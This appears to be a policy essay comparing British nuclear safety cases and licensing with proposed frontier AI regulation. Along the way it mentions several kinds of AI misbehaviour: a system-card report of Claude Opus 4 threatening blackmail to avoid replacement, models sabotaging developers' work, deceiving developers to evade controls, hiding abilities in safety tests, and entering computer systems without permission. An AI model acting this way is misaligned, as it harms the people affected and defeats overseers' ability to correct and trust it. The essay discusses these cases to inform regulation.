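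### What the government is changing

The UK government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations. Five deal directly with ALARP and paperwork, and the government's *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026) explains what it intends to do about each.

| Fingleton's recommendation | The government's plan |
|---|---|
| Shorten safety cases and write them for the people who run the plant | Industry and regulators will replace them with "concise practical statements" |
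| Have ministers define which risks are tolerable, and treat very low risks as ALARP unless there are strong reasons not to | An expert panel will define the terms by June 2026 |
| Rewrite regulators' guidance and targets so that nobody mistakes them for rules | New guidance in December 2026, as "a flexible tool, not a checklist" |
| Replace the "gross disproportion" test with one of proportionality | Define gross disproportion in law by the end of 2026 |
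| Stop applying nuclear standards to ordinary hazards | Help companies review their arrangements, for instance for scaffolding |

The second recommendation would move the regime towards fixed rules. Fingleton considered and rejected a "safe harbour", a fixed level of risk at which a company would automatically comply, but a strong presumption that very low risks are ALARP would work in much the same way. It would also reduce paperwork for the same reason that a fixed rule does.

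ONR has done some of its share. It has set up a policy team that runs workshops for inspectors and companies on what relevant good practice means, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles* (2026). It has also published revised guidance on safety cases, as *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported in September. At the end of that month, ONR issued a policy on inspectors' use of good practice, which lets them draw on examples from outside the nuclear industry.

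Progress elsewhere has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. The definitions of risk were more than 90 days late, so ONR had to consult without them on its new Safety Assessment Principles, due in December.

The government says its plan is "not deregulation", and it is leaving the legal dose limits alone, but people who fear weaker safety still have reason to worry about changes to the test of gross disproportion. At present the company in the earlier example may have to spend up to about £9 million to prevent £900,000 of harm. If a new test only weighed cost against benefit, the company could refuse to spend more than £900,000. Fingleton would not go that far, because he wants the test to take account of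 how serious the risk is. The government promises to keep the present level of protection, but much depends on the final wording.

The government also plans to give ONR a legal objective to further economic growth, climate and national security goals. That would bring it a little closer to the old US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The industry's performance is another reason for caution. According to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), ONR's chief inspector said in October that the sector was safe but its performance variable, citing shortfalls at Sellafield and the problems at Hartlepool.

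### The Nimrod Review

A long safety case can also miss the danger it was meant to find. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister whom the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that leaking fuel had probably touched an extremely hot air pipe. The danger came from changes engineers had made to the aircraft decades earlier.

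The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems prepared for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the crash. It covered the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but BAE and the ministry wrongly treated a fire there as improbable. BAE presented its work as finished without making clear to the ministry that about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

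Haddon-Cave called the safety case "lamentable" and believed a careful one would have prevented the crash. He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore saw it as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

He also criticised safety cases in general. Many were too long and obscure, and outside consultants often wrote them with little help from the people who flew or repaired the machines. He wanted to call them "risk cases" and have organisations write short ones themselves. Sixteen years later Fingleton made many of the same complaints, including about defence. Asking companies to write less will probably not work on its own as long as a missing chapter can still delay them.

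### What AI developers already write

AI developers usually publish a "system card" with a major model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards they added. These documents have grown quickly. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, published in February 2025, had 43 pages. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, published three months later, had 120, and its card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, had more than 200.

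Some of this length is useful. The 120-page card reported that, in an invented office scenario, Claude Opus 4 often tried to avoid being replaced by threatening to expose an engineer's affair. A company that wrote only what the law required might have left that out.

The total is still small by nuclear standards. If eight developers each released six models a year with 200-page cards, they would produce 9,600 pages. At three minutes a page, one inspector could read them all in 12 working weeks. Checking their claims would take far longer. When a developer reports that its model failed a hacking test, an inspector cannot tell from the card whether the testers gave the model enough time or the right tools. She would need to see the records or repeat the test.

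System cards mostly report results, whereas a safety case must also argue that the results show the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's risk reports come closer to a safety case. In 2025, METR reviewed the company's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning, which it could do only because the report set out an argument.

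If a regulator could withhold consent, AI developers would have an even stronger reason than nuclear companies to pad their documents. In the previous section's example, delaying a model cost its developer $62.5 million a week, so a three-week delay would cost $187.5 million. It would be worth spending $50,000 on an extra chapter to avoid a 1 in 3,750 chance of such a delay. No state official in California can hold up a release in this way, which may be why developers there can still choose what to include.

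Overlapping laws also add paperwork. At Winfrith, a nuclear site in Dorset, a new regulator took over supervision of asbestos removal after four years and withdrew the approved plan. The site's operator had to get a second licence and keep duplicate records, which added £8.5 million in costs and a year's delay, but the work stayed the same. California's and New York's laws are similar enough for one document to satisfy much of both, but the EU's Code of Practice requires a separate report on each model for the AI Office.

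### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, so she thought they should try to show that it is unsafe. An AI developer is also tempted to infer that its next model is safe because its earlier models have caused no disaster. This resembles the reasoning about the Nimrod, except that the next model may have abilities that the earlier ones lacked.

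It may also be impossible to write a strong safety case for a very capable model in time. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that companies were unlikely to manage it if very powerful AI arrived within about four years. A regulator that demanded one anyway could either stop every release or accept documents that only looked convincing. Stopping the release might be right for a dangerous model, but the regulator would face heavy pressure to accept the document.

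### When AI writes the safety case

AI could greatly reduce the work of writing and reading these documents. Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced in 2025 that they would use AI to help draft safety documents for American nuclear plants. In Britain, Fingleton wants the nuclear industry to use AI as a tool for its safety experts, and ONR has promised to use it to reduce administrative burdens, according to HM Treasury's *Annex B Update Against the Regulation Action Plan*.

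Cheaper writing makes padding worse. If AI cut the cost of a chapter from £50,000 to £500, the nuclear company in the first example would include it to avoid even a 1 in 42,000 chance of delay. Inspectors would then need AI to read the safety case, which could pass from one machine to another without anyone understanding it. The engineers would also lose much of the benefit of writing the case themselves, because people often find gaps in an argument when they try to write it down.

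AI review could still do checks that inspectors have no time for, such as comparing every figure in a safety case with the original test records. But a reviewing model from the same developer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the safety case, and may even be the model under review. A regulator could use a rival company's model instead, though the developer would object to a competitor's system reading its secrets.

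Inspectors can also question the people who signed the safety case. An engineer who understands why a safeguard should work can explain it without the document and say what would change her mind. If she can't, the inspector has found a gap in her understanding that might not have been apparent from 200 well-written pages.

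## Which frontier AI requirements should be fixed rules

Some of the paperwork under goal-setting comes from requiring developers to make an argument where a date or a signature would be enough. For example, a developer that has 72 hours to report a serious incident doesn't need to write a chapter defending its choice of deadline. Lawmakers can avoid this paperwork by choosing the form of each requirement separately. Schuett and colleagues devised a method for doing this and tried it on nine AI safety practices.

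### Eight questions

The first four questions limit how specific a requirement should be.

1. How well do experts understand the risk? If nobody can trace the steps from a model to the harm, a detailed rule may miss it.
2. Is it clear what a company should do? A rule is safer to write where good practice exists and riskier where companies differ a lot.
3. How much does legal certainty matter? A law that covers thousands of companies probably needs more of it than a law that covers eight.
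4. How far do the companies' interests match the aim of the law? The further apart they are, the stronger the case for a rule or for close oversight.

The other four settle who should write the details, which could be the legislature, the regulator or a body that publishes voluntary standards.

5. Who has the expertise and the information?
6. How often will the details need to change, and how long does each change take?
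7. Whose interests fit the aim of the law? A standards body full of company staff may mainly want cheap compliance, while a regulator may want to avoid accidents at any cost.
8. Can the legislature or regulator supervise whoever writes the details, and take the job back?

On these questions, the case for fixed rules against the theft of model weights is mixed. Experts know the basic defences against ordinary theft, so the law can require them. They know much less about attacks peculiar to AI, where a detailed rule could easily be wrong. A developer wants to keep its weights from rivals, but it may spend too little on security because other people would suffer most of the harm if terrorists stole them. Intelligence agencies probably know more than any AI company about how state hackers work, and a regulator could write detailed rules with their help. Schuett and colleagues place security midway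 between goals and rules.

The nine practices come from a list the British government published before its 2023 AI Safety Summit. The table gives the paper's verdicts.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should fill in the details |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with capability thresholds | Abstract | Each company, under the regulator's oversight |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Abstract, even in voluntary standards | Each company |
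| Reporting information about models | Quite specific | Regulator |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Regulator and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels through which outsiders report flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, looser for flaws peculiar to AI | Regulator for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for the rest |
| Marking AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, drawing on companies' expertise |
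| Research on risks | Abstract, though access for outside researchers can be more specific | Government for the main subjects; companies and researchers for the methods |
| Preventing misuse by customers | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for the objectives; companies for the means |
| Checking training data for dangerous material | Quite abstract | Mostly companies |

Reporting requirements can be specific because officials already know roughly what to ask for, and many companies already publish similar documents. Companies also have a reason to withhold information, so a developer told to disclose "appropriate" information may well leave out the embarrassing parts.

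One argument for keeping testing requirements abstract is that a model's score depends heavily on how skilfully the tester uses prompts, tools and extra training to draw out what it can do. The best technique differs from model to model, and the developer's staff know their own model best. But they also know best how to avoid bringing out an ability. This makes it a good argument against fixing a test in law, but a much weaker one for letting a company assess its own models.

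Schuett and colleagues call their framework "a rather coarse tool" and are unsure of the exact positions in it. American states have since drawn much the same line between fixed rules and abstract duties. California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists what the report on a new model must contain, including the languages it supports, but leaves the safeguards to the company. Illinois starts with its simplest duties. The disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from January 2027, and the frameworks and audits a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The states have mostly left out the close oversight that was supposed to accompany the abstract duties.

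### What the nuclear licence fixes

The British nuclear licence has faced the same choice 36 times. Most of its conditions set goals. Besides the seven-member safety committee and the 30-year record of nuclear material sent elsewhere, ONR's handbook contains these fixed requirements, with the number of the condition in brackets:

- Post notices that explain the warning signals, the emergency exits and what to do in a fire (8).

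- Give ONR a plan showing every building that might affect safety, and a new plan whenever one of them changes (16).
- Put the instructions for any operation that may affect safety in writing (24).
- Record the amount and location of all radioactive material on the site (25).
- Produce a signed and dated report of every inspection and test of equipment that may affect safety (28).

The only figures the conditions fix are numbers of people, days or years. They set no temperatures, pressures or wall thicknesses, so the same words work for a reactor, a fuel factory and a dockyard. An inspector can check each item by looking at it. The fixed conditions also supply much of the evidence for judging whether the goals are met, because an inspector could hardly decide whether maintenance was adequate without the signed reports.

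ONR can set technical numbers separately from the licence conditions. Under condition 18, for example, a licensee must tell ONR at once if the average radiation dose to a group of people exceeds a level that ONR specifies. ONR can change these numbers by writing to the licensee.

An AI licence could copy several of these conditions almost directly. Instead of a record of radioactive material, the developer would keep a register of every copy of a frontier model's weights, showing where each copy is and who can access it. Instead of a site plan, it would send the regulator a list of the models it is training or using internally, and update the list when it changed.

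### Sorting the requirements

The nuclear conditions and the eight questions suggest a similar test. A requirement suits a fixed rule if an outsider can check it without judging how dangerous a model is and it would still make sense for next year's model.

| Requirement | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who the law covers | Fixed rule that the regulator can update | A company has to know before it starts training |
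| Deadline for reporting incidents | Fixed rule | Anyone with a calendar can check it |
| Records | Fixed rule on what to keep and for how long | Inspectors need the evidence whatever the model can do |
| Protection of whistleblowers | Fixed rule | Companies have reasons to resist it, and it doesn't depend on the technology |
| Inspectors' access | Fixed rule | A right to "reasonable" access would invite an argument while the evidence was still in the company's hands |
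| Independent audit | Fixed rule on the date, the auditor's independence and who receives the report; goal for what the auditor examines | The calendar stays the same, but the dangers worth examining change |
| Security of model weights | Fixed minimum with a goal above it | Experts agree on basic defences but not on how to stop state hackers |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Goal, with a fixed duty to test at set stages | A good test may last only months |
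| Capability thresholds | The company proposes them, and they become fixed for that company once the regulator approves | Nobody yet knows the right level, but a company shouldn't be able to move it alone |
| Safeguards | Goal | What works on one model may fail on the next |
| Absolute prohibitions | Fixed rule covering a few acts of the developer | A developer controls its own acts better than its models' abilities |

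Some of these rules are harder to write than they look. California requires a report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois allows 72 hours for most incidents, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). But these deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. Three of California's four kinds of incident require that somebody has already suffered harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, but only if this shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which the developer is the first to judge. A plainer definition, which would have covered the Hugging Face breach, would be any entry by a model into a computer system that it had no permission to enter.

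California's protection for whistleblowers is detailed and mostly well designed. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. But these protections cover only staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices a problem while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A rule covering everyone who works for the developer, including contractors, would be just as easy to check.

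### Computing power or company

Any of these duties can be useless if it applies to the wrong companies. American state laws combine thresholds of 10^26 computing operations and $500 million in revenue, while the EU relies mainly on computing operations.

A large advantage of a threshold based on computing power is that developers can predict before training starts whether they will cross it. California's duties therefore begin when a company starts training a model that it intends to take past the threshold. The threshold also covers a well-funded new laboratory that has not yet sold anything.

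Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would drop the training-compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they cite o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It beat many larger models at coding, partly because it spent longer working out each answer, and almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations in training.

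Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that anyone can define training computation precisely. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from the middle, or let a model keep learning after release, and legislators have to specify which of these operations count. California's law includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but does not mention generating training data. Another state could count differently, and a company near the threshold has an incentive to choose the counting method that keeps it below.

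Their alternative is to cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose AI. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and they expect a frontier regime to cover perhaps five to ten American companies. Spending changes more slowly than models do, and rules that cover the company can address dangers that no single model creates, such as a spy stealing a training method or an employee sabotaging the monitoring system. The law also does not have to define a "new" model, because the company can report on all its models at regular intervals.

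A company could try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already know how to treat linked companies as one, and with so few developers the split would be obvious. Defining spending is a bigger problem. In the sample wording, research counts if it has the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a model with roughly human reasoning, and a company like Google would have to separate that work from everything else it does. The most serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and say they don't have a very good answer.

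A revenue test is worse than a spending test for catching dangerous work. Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion, spends $2 billion a year on training and sells nothing. With no revenue, it would not count as a "large" developer in California, so it would not need a safety framework. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the clause on penalties names only large developers, so the state apparently could not fine it for failing to report.

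From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions. It has to consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A test based on computing power lets a company tell in advance whether it is covered, but outsiders have trouble verifying the answer because their estimates are often wrong by a factor of two. Spending is easier to verify because an accountant can check it.

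The two triggers could bring different duties. Crossing the computing threshold would bring only light ones, such as registering with the regulator and reporting incidents, so it would matter less that the threshold covers more companies every year. Spending above $1 billion would bring the full licence. A separate power to license a smaller company with an unusually dangerous model would cover part of the gap that Ball and Ramakrishnan leave, but only if the regulator found out about the model.

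### Numerical limits on risk

A legislature could also set a numerical limit on the risk a developer may impose on the public. ONR's draft principles already contain such figures for nuclear accidents. Elected politicians, rather than each company, would then decide how much danger is acceptable. A company's safety case would also be easier to criticise, because the company could no longer define "acceptable" as whatever it had achieved.

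It is hard to show that a model meets the limit. Suppose the law allows a 1 in 1,000 chance a year that a developer's model makes a biological attack possible. One team of experts thinks that 10 groups a year would try, and that the model raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 100,000. The added risk is then 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of the limit. A second team thinks that 50 groups would try and that the model adds 1 in 5,000 to each group's chance, which makes 1 in 100 a year, ten times the limit. Both teams could defend their guesses, and a few years without an attack would not show which was right, so the developer would naturally submit the lower estimate.

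British nuclear law sets a binding limit on a worker's radiation dose, which a badge can measure. Nobody can measure the chance of a rare accident, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation's figures for accidents are only a guide.

AI law could follow the same division. Testers can measure how often attempts to trick a model get past its safeguards, and Schuett and colleagues suggest that standards could one day set a required level of resistance. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. This result holds only for the kinds of attack the testers thought of, and somebody may publish a new one soon afterwards. Such a limit is still a usable rule if the developer has to repeat the test regularly.

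The regulator would do better to publish a guide figure for the overall risk of disaster than to set a legal limit. A fixed rule would require every safety case to state the developer's estimate of that risk, the range it considers plausible and the assumptions behind it. Inspectors could then compare companies' assumptions, and a developer that assumed 10 groups when everyone else assumed 50 would have to explain why.

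### Forbidden capabilities and forbidden acts

Schuett and colleagues mention two stricter kinds of rule, a list of prohibited model capabilities and a cap on the computing power developers may use. They think such rules might be suitable if experts knew which safety measures worked. Supporters of a list can reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to leave to a test of reasonable practicability. A company can always argue that a further safeguard costs too much, but no commercial benefit would justify selling a model that can design a new pandemic virus and explain how to make it. A ban would also remove any advantage in being the first company to release such a model.

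But many dangerous abilities are also useful. A model that finds weaknesses in an electricity company's software can help a criminal break in or help the company repair them. Developers also often discover what a model can do only during training or afterwards. If merely having a forbidden capability is illegal, a developer that looks for it risks proving that it has broken the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that laws triggered by dangerous properties would discourage companies from investigating those properties. Under such a law, OpenAI's announcement in August that it could not rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability would have come close to admitting an offence.

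A cap on computing power avoids that incentive, because a developer knows how much it is using before the model can do anything. But a cap would also block harmless models, and it would become less effective as developers learned to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

Most of the prohibitions in the nuclear licence forbid the licensee to do something without ONR's consent, such as selling part of the site. A list of dangerous capabilities could work the same way. A developer that found one in its model would have to tell the regulator and could not use or release the model without consent, so a developer that tested honestly would discuss the result with the regulator instead of being prosecuted for it. The developer would still lose time and money while it waited, so the regulator would also need to run its own tests.

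Outright bans suit acts that the developer chooses. It could be an offence to train a model to do badly in safety tests, to give the regulator false test results, or to let a model approve changes to its own safeguards. SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A model's own acts are harder to ban, because no developer can promise that its model will never commit them. SB 53 has a useful list of such acts in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes conduct without meaningful human supervision that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list draws on criminal law, which changes slowly, so it should outlast any list of technical abilities. If a model did one of these things, the law could require the developer to stop using it and report the act at once, and punish only developers that had ignored warnings or failed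 to stop.

### A short licence schedule

A licence that put these choices together might include the following conditions. The wording and figures are invented.

Five requirements should be fixed rules. If a model enters a computer system without permission, the licensee must report it within 72 hours of discovering it, whether or not anyone has suffered harm, and within 24 hours if a life is at risk. The licensee must keep a register of every copy of a frontier model's weights, showing where each copy is and who has access to it, and must keep each entry for ten years. It must give inspectors immediate access to any model, record or member of staff, including models it has not released. Nobody may copy a frontier model's weights to a new location without the written approval of two named people. The licensee must not train a model to conceal its abilities in a test. Four other requirements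 should be goals. The licensee must make and implement adequate arrangements to find and assess dangerous capabilities in its models, during training and before any internal use or release. It must propose capability thresholds to the regulator, with reasons, and must not change an approved threshold without the regulator's approval. It must reduce the risk from each model so far as is reasonably practicable, and must produce an adequate safety case to show that it has done so. It must also make and implement adequate arrangements to protect model weights from theft.

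The first five conditions could take effect as soon as the regulator had a few inspectors. The other four need specialists. Condition 8 uses the words "reasonably practicable" so that a legislature could make the developer prove it could not have done more, as British safety law does.

Each goal could have its own event that triggers a fixed rule. Naming the event in advance matters because governments tend to delay making rules, as England did over combustible cladding.

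| Goal | Event | Rule that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Finding dangerous capabilities | Two laboratories, working separately, get matching results from the same test on three successive generations of models | Every licensee must run that test |
| 7. Capability thresholds | The regulator has approved much the same threshold for most licensees | One threshold for all of them |
| 8. Safeguards | A safeguard has withstood a year of outside attacks at several companies, or an incident has occurred that a known safeguard would have prevented | Every licensee must install it or something at least as strong |
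| 9. Protecting weights | A security agency has published a standard for AI companies and at least one licensee has met it | The standard becomes the minimum |

The overall goal would stay in force alongside each new rule, so a developer that ran the compulsory test would still have to look for dangers the test missed. The regulator would also need a way to remove rules. Once every new model got the same result on a test, the regulator could drop that test by publishing a notice, and condition 6 would apply alone until somebody built a better test.
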